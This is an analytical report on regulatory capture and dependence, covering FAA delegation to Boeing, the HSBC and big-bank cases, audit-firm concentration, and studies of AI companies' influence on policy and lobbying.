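### Capture, lack of capacity or dependence

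Capture best explains how the delegation system grew. In 2012, after Congress told the FAA to resolve problems with its certification process, the agency set up an advisory committee co-chaired by an FAA manager, Ali Bahrami, and a Boeing employee who advised on the company's own delegation programme. The FAA responded to the committee's recommendations in part by expanding ODA. Bahrami later worked for the aerospace industry's trade association before returning to run aviation safety at the FAA. This doesn't prove that he favoured anyone, and Congress itself wanted faster approvals. But the industry helped to design its own oversight, and together with the overruling of engineers, this makes a fairly strong case for influence.

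Capture explains the MCAS decision less well. Officials who don't know that a system has changed can't be approving it as a favour to the manufacturer. The immediate problem was information asymmetry, which a shortage of staff made worse. An international team of aviation regulators that reviewed the certification doubted that the FAA's Boeing office had enough engineers for its work, or that they were experienced enough. Boeing also caused some of the FAA's ignorance by describing MCAS as an addition to an old system. More engineers might have asked better questions, but managers could still have overruled them.

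Boeing is the only large US maker of airliners, so dependence could also have made the government lenient. Boeing is also a major exporter, and in 2026 it won a commitment from China for 200 aircraft, according to AirlineGeeks' *Boeing CEO*. Some regulatory decisions fit this explanation. In 2015, the FAA settled a series of enforcement cases with Boeing for $12 million, about an hour's revenue for the company. The settlement allowed for another $24 million in penalties if Boeing didn't improve, but by mid-2019 the agency had not imposed any of this, despite reports that Boeing had missed some of its obligations.

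After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency issued a warning to pilots and let the plane keep flying. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, by which time China, the EU, Canada and others had done so.

Yet the FAA kept the plane on the ground for 20 months, and later limited production for years. Both measures cost Boeing far more than any fine. A firm too big to regulate wouldn't have faced them. Boeing's size may have delayed these sanctions until after people had died or nearly died, but it didn't prevent them. The FAA could also punish Boeing without putting it out of business, because grounding one model left the others flying and a production limit left the factory open.

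The criminal case is more ambiguous. A conviction could have threatened Boeing's contracts with the US military, which gave the government a reason to avoid one. But prosecutors were ready to accept a guilty plea in 2024, and when they dropped the plea they cited the uncertainty of a trial. It's hard to tell how much weight they gave to the country's need for Boeing.

A better test of dependence would compare Boeing with smaller manufacturers. The House Transportation Committee investigated only Boeing's delegation programme, so its findings don't show whether the FAA was more lenient with its largest client. The international team observed that the FAA let Boeing approve some certification plans, which did not seem to be widespread at other companies, but the team hadn't studied those companies thoroughly. Four manufacturers together approved 94% of their own work, so Boeing's size alone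 can't explain extensive delegation.

### The defence of delegation

Aviation authorities worldwide delegate some certification work to manufacturers because the manufacturers' engineers know their products better than officials do. Defenders of this practice can also point to the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death in an accident from 2010 to 2018, over about 90 million flights.

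This record is weaker evidence for the present system than it looks. It covers only US airlines, so it leaves out both MAX crashes, even though the FAA had certified the plane. It also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. Airliners fly for decades, so the FAA had probably approved most of those in service during these years under the older system, in which it appointed the delegates. Two prominent Boeing models developed under ODA, the 787 and the 737 MAX, were grounded over safety problems, though the committee accepts that delegation wasn't the only cause.

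If the FAA replaced all 1,500 Boeing delegates with full-time officials at an assumed $200,000 a year each, including overheads, it would cost $300 million a year, or about $600,000 for every MAX that Boeing builds at 42 a month. A levy on Boeing could cover that, since an airliner sells for tens of millions of dollars. Finding the officials would be harder, because most engineers with the right experience already work for Boeing or its suppliers, and those the FAA hired would have to keep up with designs from outside the company.

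The FAA has an alternative to both ODA and hiring 1,500 new officials. It could appoint the delegates itself, talk to them directly and protect their pay, while Boeing continued to employ them. Under the older system, the FAA did appoint the delegates and talk to them directly, and the 2020 act restored part of its role in appointing them. The agency would need enough skilled engineers to understand what the delegates tell them, but it wouldn't have to match Boeing's workforce.

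### What carries over to AI

Like Boeing, AI companies do much of their own safety testing. The MCAS redesign resembles a company retraining a model, or giving it access to new tools, after an agency has reviewed its tests. The agency would then have approved a different system from the one customers use. Requiring companies to report such changes would help, as would a rule allowing employees who test models for the government to take their concerns straight to it. Boeing's delegates had several well-founded concerns years before the crashes but had no duty to pass them on.

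The biggest difference from AI is that aviation had agreed standards. Federal guidance assumed a pilot reaction time of four seconds, so anyone who saw a result of more than ten seconds knew something was wrong. AI has no comparable figure for how often a model may evade monitoring or help with a dangerous request. Boeing's delegates check designs against government rules, but employees doing the same job at an AI company would often have to decide what counts as safe enough. Delegation would therefore give the company much of the rule-making as well as the checking.

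Officials can also test an aircraft in ways that resemble actual use. The certification programme for the MAX 10 included nearly 1,000 test flights, according to Boeing (2026), and the finished planes share the approved design. An AI model, by contrast, may receive requests that no tester thought of. The FAA failed to catch the fault in MCAS even though a simulator had already revealed it. An AI agency with the same staffing and delegation would have less reliable tests and find it harder to know what the company had left out.

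## The big banks and audit firms

Lenders charge a bank less interest if they expect a government to rescue it. Researchers can estimate this discount from bond yields and credit ratings, and use it to gauge how much the state depends on the bank. They have no such measure of Boeing's importance to the United States and can only infer it from what officials did.

### How an expected rescue changes a bank

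A government might rescue a bank because it is big, hard to replace, closely tied to other banks or too complicated to wind up. The IMF (2014) therefore prefers the term "too important to fail".

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of getting into serious trouble in a given year, in which case its lenders would lose half their money. The lenders charge an extra 1 percentage point of interest to cover that risk (2% × 50%). If they believe there is a 60% chance that the government would repay them in full, their expected loss falls to 0.4 points. The bank then saves 0.6 points on everything it borrows, or $6 billion a year on $1 trillion of debt.

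Cheap debt encourages the bank to borrow more and grow. Its lenders have little reason to check what it does with the money, so it can also take more risk without paying much more to borrow. Growth and risk-taking both make a crisis more likely and more damaging, which makes a rescue more likely. Some rescues then make large banks even larger. In 2008, the US authorities supported JPMorgan Chase's purchases of Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Wells Fargo's purchase of Wachovia.

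A government can sincerely promise never to rescue a bank, but lenders won't believe it if they think a rescue would be the government's best choice once the bank is failing.

### What the expectation is worth

The extra risk-taking makes the advantage hard to measure. If recklessness raises the example bank's chance of trouble to 3%, lenders charge it 0.6 points. A cautious bank without government backing still pays 1 point, so the reckless bank's advantage appears to be 0.4 points. But the reckless bank would pay 1.5 points if lenders expected no rescue, so the expectation of a rescue is worth 0.9 points. For this and other reasons, the IMF distrusts simple comparisons of bond yields, in which big US banks often appeared to have no advantage.

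The IMF used two other methods. One compares the actual price of insurance against a bank's default with an estimate based on the bank's share price. Shareholders usually lose their money even when a government saves the lenders, so share prices reflect the risk of trouble but much less of the expected rescue. The other method uses credit ratings, because agencies disclose how much of a bank's rating depends on expected support.

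| Area | Funding advantage in 2013, percentage points | Value to the largest global banks, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | at least 0.15 | $15–70 billion |
| Japan | 0.25–0.60 | $25–110 billion |
| United Kingdom | 0.20–0.60 | $20–110 billion |
| Euro area | 0.60–0.90 | $90–300 billion |

The ranges are wide because different methods give different estimates, and the euro area's figures partly reflect its government debt crisis. In most countries the advantage had fallen since 2009, but the IMF's estimate of what support would be worth to a bank already in distress had hardly changed. Lenders apparently thought big banks had become less likely to get into trouble, but about as likely as before to be rescued if they did.

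The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found something similar in *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014). It used 42 statistical models for each year to compare the borrowing costs of US banking groups with $1 trillion in assets and those with $10 billion. All 42 showed the larger groups borrowing more cheaply in 2008 and 2009, but more than half showed them paying more for 2011 to 2013. When GAO assumed that credit risk was as high as in the crisis, its analysis suggested that the larger groups might still have an advantage. A government guarantee is worth little to a bank that nobody expects to fail, so a small subsidy in a calm year is weak evidence that the government could let the bank fail.

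Six years later, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among 24 countries and jurisdictions, took up the question in a consultation draft, *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020). The draft found that the advantage had declined since 2012 but was still at least as large as before the crisis. This comparison may slightly understate the reforms' effect, because investors before 2007 were underestimating risk of every kind.

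### The decision not to prosecute HSBC

Between 2006 and 2010, HSBC's US bank failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from its Mexican affiliate, and drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the US bank. HSBC also disguised payments for customers in Iran, Sudan and other countries under US sanctions. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, uses internal Treasury emails to reconstruct how the Justice Department handled the case.

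By early September 2012, the US Justice Department's money laundering section had recommended asking HSBC to plead guilty. On a conference call on 4 September, the section's chief told other agencies, including Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised HSBC, that the department was considering it. Six days later George Osborne, the British finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, with a copy to the Treasury secretary. He warned that prosecuting such a bank could spread panic and threaten economic stability, particularly in Europe and Asia.

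The argument centred on HSBC's US charter, its licence to operate. A conviction would have obliged a US regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking it. On the next call, the FSA described HSBC as the second most systemically important bank in the world and said that even a threat to the charter could bring "a global financial disaster". It wanted every agency to have contingency plans before any prosecution, though it didn't argue outright against one.

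A US Treasury under secretary later testified that the Justice Department had asked about the likely effects and that the Treasury had said it couldn't give a meaningful assessment. So the strongest warnings came from HSBC's home country, whose government had its own reasons to protect the bank.

On 7 November, HSBC's executives went to Washington to argue against a guilty plea. Attorney General Eric Holder and the head of the criminal division, Lanny Breuer, offered them a deferred prosecution agreement. Holder told them to take it or leave it and gave them a week to finish. HSBC negotiated for another month and got some of the terms softened. Under the first draft, for example, an executive with a failing compliance score would lose the whole year's bonus, while under the final version a senior executive "could" lose it.

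Under the agreement of 11 December, HSBC admitted the violations, agreed to improve its controls over five years and paid about $1.92 billion in penalties to the US authorities. One analyst put that at five weeks of the bank's income. Prosecutors charged no individual.

The Republican staff concluded that Holder and other leaders "overruled" their own prosecutors for fear of the economic consequences. That reading is plausible, but the staff were writing about a Democratic administration in an election year, and the committee never formally adopted their conclusion. The Justice Department refused to hand over its records, so the staff had only what Treasury officials had heard and written down. The emails show that the money laundering section wanted a guilty plea and that senior officials asked about side effects and then settled for less, but they don't record Holder's reasons.

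In March 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee that some financial institutions had become so large that prosecuting them was difficult, because charges might harm the national or even the world economy. Two months later he said people had misconstrued this. He said banks were "not too big to jail" and that the Justice Department would bring any case it could prove. Another official testified that the side effects of prosecution were never the deciding factor.

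In written answers reproduced in emptywheel's *As Part of Confirmation Process, Loretta Lynch Suggested DOJ Didn't Have Enough* (2016), Loretta Lynch, whose office had handled the case, said prosecutors had carefully considered whether they had enough admissible evidence against individuals. She also cited a judge's view that the agreement "accomplishes a great deal". A shortage of evidence might explain why no banker stood trial, but not the treatment of the bank, which had admitted the offences.

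HSBC is therefore a fairly strong case of dependence, but officials may have exaggerated the danger. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2014, and five more large banks, including JPMorgan Chase, did so in 2015. Regulators let them keep their licences, and no panic followed. A conviction had been so frightening in 2012 largely because a bank could lose its licence, and US officials controlled that decision. Letting convicted banks keep their licences makes it easier to convict them, but it also makes conviction a milder punishment.

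Prosecuting individuals avoids the problem. Hardouin (2017) points out in *Too big to fail, too big to jail* that the risk to the financial system comes from the institution, so it is no reason to spare the individuals who broke the law.

### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest US banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim had free access to the staff, on the understanding that the results would stay secret. Two years later, a commission investigating the crisis released them along with hundreds of other documents.

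According to ProPublica, Beim described supervisors who showed the banks "excessive deference" and managers who diluted findings until everybody could agree on them. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to delete the remark, but he refused. If three weeks is typical, moving examiners every few years, as the New York Fed tries to do, happens much too late to prevent capture.

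Much of what Beim found wasn't capture in the strict sense. Examiners were afraid of contradicting their own bosses, and long meetings about growing risks ended without anyone deciding what to do. CU Times (2014) reported that some of the people Beim interviewed blamed the deference on a lack of seniority and training, which is a problem of capacity. But examiners also complained of too little support from their superiors when banks objected to their work, so pressure from the banks mattered too.

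Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak their minds. The New York Fed then recruited specialists including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer. It stationed her at Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and fired her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

Many of the recordings concern a deal from January 2012. For a fee of $40 million, Goldman agreed to hold some of the shares that the Spanish bank Santander owned in its Brazilian subsidiary, and to return them after a few years. This helped Santander announce, six months before a deadline, that it had enough capital. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get the Fed's agreement, but a Goldman executive said it was there only for the firm's benefit, and the team dropped the point.

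Afterwards, one examiner worried that tough questions might discourage Goldman from volunteering such information. The law already required Goldman to answer the Fed's questions, but examiners can ask only about deals they know of, and they knew of this one because Goldman had told them. Information asymmetry can therefore make officials deferential even if they want nothing else from the firm.

Silva's caution also has a more innocent explanation. The Fed's general counsel had warned him against claiming powers the Fed didn't have, and an agency that allows a legal transaction is obeying the law.

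It's harder to explain Segarra's last weeks that way. Her boss spent 40 minutes urging her to change her conclusion that Goldman lacked a policy on conflicts of interest. She offered to submit her findings and let her superiors overrule her, but that didn't satisfy her boss. The New York Fed says it dismissed her only for her performance, and some colleagues had found her abrasive. Goldman called her concerns "off base", according to Alabama Public Radio (2014), though it changed its conflicts policy after the recordings came out. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

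Segarra chose what to record, and her recordings cover one team at one bank, so they can't show how common such deference is. Lambert found that banks that lobbied tended to escape penalties, and the recordings suggest one way a bank could do so. An examiner's finding has to get past several layers of managers before it can become an enforcement action. If those managers drop it, the many hours that supervisors spend at large banks offer no protection.

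### Audit firms: from five to four

Only a few accounting firms are large enough to audit a multinational company, and at the start of 2002 there were five. That March, federal prosecutors indicted one of them, Arthur Andersen, for obstruction of justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, an energy company that had collapsed amid an accounting fraud. Clients began to leave before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing US public companies by the end of August because the market regulator's rules bar convicted felons from that work.

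In 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly. By then the firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, had almost ceased to exist.

Prosecutors had destroyed Andersen, one of only five firms in an essential industry, and the economy withstood the loss. The remaining four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) took on most of Andersen's large clients within months, often along with the staff who had audited them. An AI company's customers would find it harder to switch, because they couldn't take its model to a rival.

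KPMG sold tax shelters that helped rich clients evade about $2.5 billion in tax. In August 2005 it admitted this in a deferred prosecution agreement, paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even affect the national economy.

Gonzales's argument would apply to any large employer, but the small number of audit firms made it much stronger. US law forbids a firm to audit a company while selling it certain other services. A multinational might use one of the four firms as its auditor, a second to design its accounting software and a third to run its internal audits. It could then switch quickly to only one other firm, and to none if that firm closed. Going from four firms to three can therefore do more harm than going from five to four did.

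It is unclear how much this influenced the prosecutors. After Andersen, they became more reluctant to indict companies in general, and many companies that were far easier to replace also received deferred prosecution agreements.

KPMG took the threat of indictment seriously. Under pressure from prosecutors, it stopped paying the legal fees of former partners and employees who faced charges. A judge ruled that the government had violated their rights by applying this pressure and dismissed the cases against thirteen of them.

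### Capital, failure plans and stress tests

After the 2008 crisis, the G20 group of large economies agreed on reforms to make rescues less likely and less expensive. The simplest was to require banks to hold more capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. If a bank's $100 billion in assets lose 6% of their value, it becomes insolvent with $5 billion in capital but survives with $8 billion. The most important banks must hold an extra layer of capital that generally rises as they grow, which makes growth more expensive. *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (Hellwig, 2021) stresses that extra capital also protects other banks, because a bank with plenty of it doesn't have to sell assets in a hurry after a loss.

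Failure plans are supposed to let a big bank fail without chaos. The bank and its regulators work out in advance how to keep its essential services going, and the largest banks must issue debt that can absorb losses. Suppose the bank above loses all $8 billion of its capital but has issued $10 billion of such debt. Regulators can turn the debt into shares, which gives the bank new capital at the lenders' expense. Lenders who know this have a reason to watch the bank.

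In a stress test, a regulator estimates how much each bank would lose in an imagined recession. All the banks face the same scenario, so the regulator can compare them. But a test covers only the dangers its designers thought of. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 had very low interest rates. In March 2023, rising rates brought down Silicon Valley Bank, which wasn't yet subject to the test but might well have passed it.

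A failure plan works only if officials are willing to use it during a crisis, whereas capital is already in place when the losses come.

The Financial Stability Board (2021) concluded in its final evaluation that the reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to wind up, and that the benefits to society exceeded the costs. Investors had begun to demand higher interest on debt that would bear losses, especially from riskier banks. The Board acknowledged that the evidence was mostly indirect because so few banks had failed. In its 2020 draft, it counted only three nationally important banks that authorities had put through the new procedures since 2016, and five that had received public money. The average global bank still had more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 jurisdictions. Hellwig argued that winding up such a bank remained politically unworkable.

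### The rescue of Credit Suisse

The first real test with a bank of global importance came in March 2023. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements and had a plan for its own failure, but after years of scandals and losses its customers were withdrawing money faster than it could sustain. The Swiss authorities set the plan aside and arranged for UBS, the country's largest bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses, and the central bank lent heavily.

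Some of the reforms helped. Credit Suisse's shareholders lost most of their investment, and the regulator wrote off about 16 billion francs of bonds that were meant to absorb losses, although a Swiss court ruled in 2025 that it had done so unlawfully. UBS gave up the government's guarantee after five months without having used it, and taxpayers lost nothing, but they had carried the risk.

The failure plan fared worse, because the authorities never used it, although a later review by the Financial Stability Board found that they could have. Switzerland's finance minister had feared that using it would set off an international financial crisis. Nobody wanted to be the first to try it on a global bank during a panic, which is close to what Hellwig had predicted.

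The takeover also made Switzerland more dependent on a single bank. The country used to have two global banks and now has only UBS, whose assets are worth roughly twice Switzerland's annual output. No other Swiss bank is large enough to buy UBS if it fails.

Silicon Valley Bank showed in the same month that a bank needn't be a giant to get help. It had about $200 billion in assets and wasn't on any list of globally important banks, but US regulators protected all its deposits, including those far above the insured limit of $250,000. Congress had loosened the rules for banks of its size in 2018, after they had lobbied for years. The Federal Reserve's own review partly blamed the looser rules, and found that supervisors had noticed some of the bank's problems without making it fix them quickly. Beim had described much the same habit among supervisors 14 years earlier.

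### Looser rules since 2023

US regulators responded to the 2023 bank failures by proposing higher capital requirements for large banks. The banks campaigned hard against the plan, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced a version with roughly half the increase, which regulators also did not adopt.

Regulators have since loosened capital requirements. A rule that took full effect in April 2026 lowers the minimum ratio of capital to total assets at the largest banks. It cuts the capital their main banking subsidiaries must hold by more than $200 billion. The requirement for the parent companies falls by less than 2%, which limits how much they can pay out to shareholders. Regulators argued that the old rule treated safe government bonds like risky loans and so discouraged banks from trading them.

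The Federal Reserve also proposed in October 2025 to publish its stress-test models and invite comments on the scenarios before each test. Outsiders could then spot mistakes, but banks could also arrange their portfolios to do well on the test. In the same month, the Fed announced plans to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. Most bank examiners work at the regional reserve banks, so the effect on inspections may be proportionally smaller. In December 2025, the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for banks' capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets.

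There are respectable arguments for each of these changes, and the fact that banks lobbied for them doesn't prove that the lobbying caused them. But the benefits of bank safety rules, like those of supervision, appear mainly in crises, so the rules are easiest to attack when nothing has gone wrong for a while. In Switzerland, where memories of a crisis are fresher, the government by contrast proposed in June 2025 to make UBS hold up to $26 billion more capital, over the bank's objections.

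## Interviews and document studies of AI policy

Researchers who study AI policy have interviewed people close to the process, categorised news reports and analysed what companies write to governments. They have mostly lacked internal emails and secret recordings like those available to investigators of HSBC and the New York Fed.

### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at US think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with policy experts in the EU and the UK. The team found interviewees through lists of AI policy experts, web searches and personal referrals, and deliberately invited people with different backgrounds and political views. They did not contact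 anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task), so the interviews do not include the companies' own account of their lobbying.

Interviewees saw a list of ways in which companies can influence policy, could add to it, and said which ones mattered most in AI. These six came up most often:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do | An example from the interviews |
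|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Shape which problems and remedies policymakers consider | Arguing that regulation would cost the United States an AI "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Make their case to policymakers directly | Private meetings and salon dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shape the research that policymakers rely on | University labs that need a company's computing power do research useful to that company |
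| Information management | 9 | Withhold information or release it selectively | OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from policymakers' respect for fame and technical skill | Politicians echo the views of a "cool tech CEO" they want to be close to |
| Media capture | 7 | Obtain favourable coverage | Paying for sponsored articles and hosting events with news organisations |

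Companies can set the policy agenda without asking for favours. Several experts worried that companies' voluntary commitments, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would become the template for law. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared such arguments to debating the military about its own statistics.

Some of the examples are ambiguous. At a conference on AI ethics, one researcher asked a small group of strong critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. That shows how common such ties are, but also that they hadn't stopped these people from criticising companies. Industry has also paid for technical staff in Congress. These staff may help legislators avoid unworkable rules, but the former staffer thought they also made the strictest forms of regulation less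 likely.

The counts show how many interviewees considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. The difference between 15 and 13 isn't meaningful because the interviews were few and the sample wasn't random. The gap between agenda-setting and political donations is more informative. Experts in only four interviews picked out donations, though another expert expected them to matter more later.

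### Weak rules or closed markets

Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many were concerned about how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that industry had captured policy.

Most also feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. They described companies seeking exemptions, or trying to move obligations from a model's developers to the businesses that deploy it. In the EU, companies had pressed for a higher computing threshold in the AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

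Only three interviewees talked about companies using regulation to affect competition, which is the classic form of capture. One of them said AI developers weren't yet trying to do this because they hadn't found a way to make much money from their products. That reason no longer holds, given how much the leading developers' revenue has grown since. Another thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

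This second argument still makes sense for frontier companies, but not for smaller ones. A safety rule that costs $10 million to comply with would add 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run, but would double the costs of a startup that spends $10 million adapting an open-weight model. A rule that applied to both could therefore protect large companies from small competitors without keeping out another large company.

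The interviews describe early 2024, and some of the experts expected the situation to change. Some didn't consider the revolving door a major problem yet, while others predicted that it would grow once AI rules took effect and companies needed people who understood them. One interviewee mentioned that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI, though this doesn't show whether the former aide got Microsoft its second seat.

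### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to classify industry influence more systematically. They drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, based on earlier research and ten months of weekly discussions among seven experts. Pairs of researchers then read 100 news articles, recorded which mechanisms each article reported, and found 249 instances.

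The most common kind was influence over public debate, such as publicising a technology's benefits without evidence, playing down its risks, or getting governments to repeat the industry's arguments. The second most common was "elusion of law", which includes breaking antitrust, privacy, copyright or labour laws, or interpreting them in a self-serving way. About half the articles also contained an argument justifying such conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

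Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues searched for news from three periods around four events: the British AI summit and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act in late 2023 and early 2024, the South Korean summit in 2024, and the French one in 2025. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. (A summary by Birhane and colleagues gives the impression that all 100 came from around the four events.)

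The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 forum articles but in only two of the 75 from Reuters. This gap probably reflects what gets reported rather than how much companies lobbied. Most lobbying happens in private and rarely makes the daily news, whereas a copyright lawsuit is public from the day someone files it. News reports can therefore show that a type of conduct exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

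Of the 75 Reuters articles, 64 (85%) contained at least one mechanism. The sample favored public disputes, so this figure doesn't measure how much AI policy is affected by capture. The researchers chose periods when companies and governments were arguing about regulation in public, kept only headlines with words such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" or "regulat", and replaced articles that turned out not to be about AI regulation. News about a rule that companies accepted without complaint was unlikely to enter the sample. Coding news about another industry in the same way would show whether 64 out of 75 is unusual.

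Many of the instances also do not meet the strict definition of capture. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking the law without influencing any official. If it goes unpunished, the regulator may lack staff, or the government may depend on the company too much to act. A minister who says that AI rules hurt innovation may have heard all sides and decided that the companies were right.

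It was often hard to decide which labels applied. Before discussing their choices, the two readers had picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. They had at least one in common for another 44 and none for the other 35. For example, one reader counted a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government, and the other didn't. They agreed to reserve that label for explicit threats. Discussion settled most disagreements, and the researchers dropped labels on which they couldn't agree, though a different team might have made different choices.

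Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether any of this conduct affected regulation, but they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. The counts alone can't justify that urgency. Their list is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

### Who supplies evidence to US regulators

Before issuing a rule, a US agency generally has to publish a draft and consider comments from the public. Companies could exploit this process by submitting so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else, which is called "information capture". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) looked for signs of this in comments on 40 federal proceedings about AI, including proposed rules and requests for information.

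The researchers started with 13,698 comments. After removing those shorter than two pages, near-identical copies and files without usable text, they had 2,664. A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited, and the researchers tested its accuracy against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. They then compared six types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

Businesses, counted separately from trade associations, were the largest group, with 709 comments, or 27% of the total. But a business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a comment of the same length from a university or civil society organisation cited nine or ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses.

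Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, and government documents about twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their own experience and leave the legal case to their associations. If so, someone who read only the companies' comments would underestimate the industry's effort.

About half of the business comments cited something the company itself had produced, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

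So industry doesn't dominate this channel by overwhelming agencies with references. But a company's most valuable information may be something it can't cite, such as unpublished test results or its engineers' experience, so a comment with few sources could reflect an information advantage. A comment with many sources isn't necessarily balanced, because they might all support the same position. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen policymakers' options, because these groups cite many kinds of sources. However, the study didn't examine how commenters used their sources.

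It also doesn't measure influence on the rules, since many of the proceedings haven't produced any. Other research suggests that evidence and influence don't always go together. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies made no related change to the binding text in about two thirds of the cases where they referred to a comment.

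### Safety research as an argument against rules

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines documents in which companies used safety work to argue for lighter regulation. In a 2024 letter about a California AI safety bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the science of testing AI models was so new that legislators shouldn't be "too prescriptive" too early. OpenAI made a similar argument to the US government in 2023 and suggested that officials help develop better tests.

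Yet the same companies present such tests as a sound basis for their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic, for instance, describes them as "strong evidence" of what a model can do. Yew and Judge see a loop in which the tests are treated as reliable enough to support self-regulation but too immature for law, so more research always comes before binding rules.

The two positions may be consistent, because a company can change its policy within a month if a test proves misleading, while a legislature might take years to amend a law. The argument becomes suspicious if companies never say what would make the science mature enough for regulation. One way to check is to ask them now for a specific standard, such as two independent teams getting the same result from the same test, and see whether they accept regulation once the tests meet it.

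The documents are good evidence that companies made these arguments, but weak evidence that the arguments worked. In 2021, Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law did exempt some open-source systems, though not high-risk ones. Yew and Judge don't try to separate Google's influence from that of others who may have wanted the same exemption. They also don't argue that the companies' safety measures are ineffective. A technique can make models safer and also help a company avoid regulation.

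### Agreement on channels, silence on concentration

The studies agree that companies influence AI policy largely by shaping how people think about it. Agenda-setting ranked first in the interviews and influence over debate ranked first in the news articles, while Yew and Judge's documents contain examples of the arguments themselves. These findings are not fully independent, because Birhane and colleagues and Yew and Judge both drew on Wei and colleagues' work. Still, bans on gifts and limits on donations would do little about this kind of influence. An agency with its own engineers and test results could better judge whether a company's argument was right.

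None of the four studies measures the effect of concentration. That would require comparing AI policy between periods when the industry has few companies and periods when it has many, or comparing proceedings that affect different numbers of firms. Wei and colleagues asked about one industry at one time. Birhane and colleagues studied a handful of large companies and no smaller ones. Tran and colleagues grouped all businesses together, from giant AI developers to small firms that only use the technology.

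Two European experts said in interviews that large corporations have more control over trade associations' decisions, and another interviewee called the appearance of an industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence". If both claims are right, a few large companies could make their own position look like the whole industry's. Small firms that joined an association to pool their lobbying would then be paying for a campaign that might not serve them.

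Researchers could use the public comments for a first test of whether concentration increases an industry's influence on regulators. They could compare proceedings that mainly affect a few model developers with those that affect thousands of businesses, looking at how far agencies moved towards the industry's position in each group and whether the largest companies got more of what they asked for than the smaller ones. They would need proceedings that ended in a binding rule, and AI policy still has few of those.

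## AI companies' lobbying, election spending and the laws that resulted

Few of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 considered political donations an important way to influence AI policy. By late September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to groups that try to influence elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). They had also built up their lobbying in Washington, where OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia had employed no lobbyists four years earlier.

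### Lobbying budgets

Those three companies' disclosures show that they spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent $37 million since the start of 2024, about half of it in 2026.

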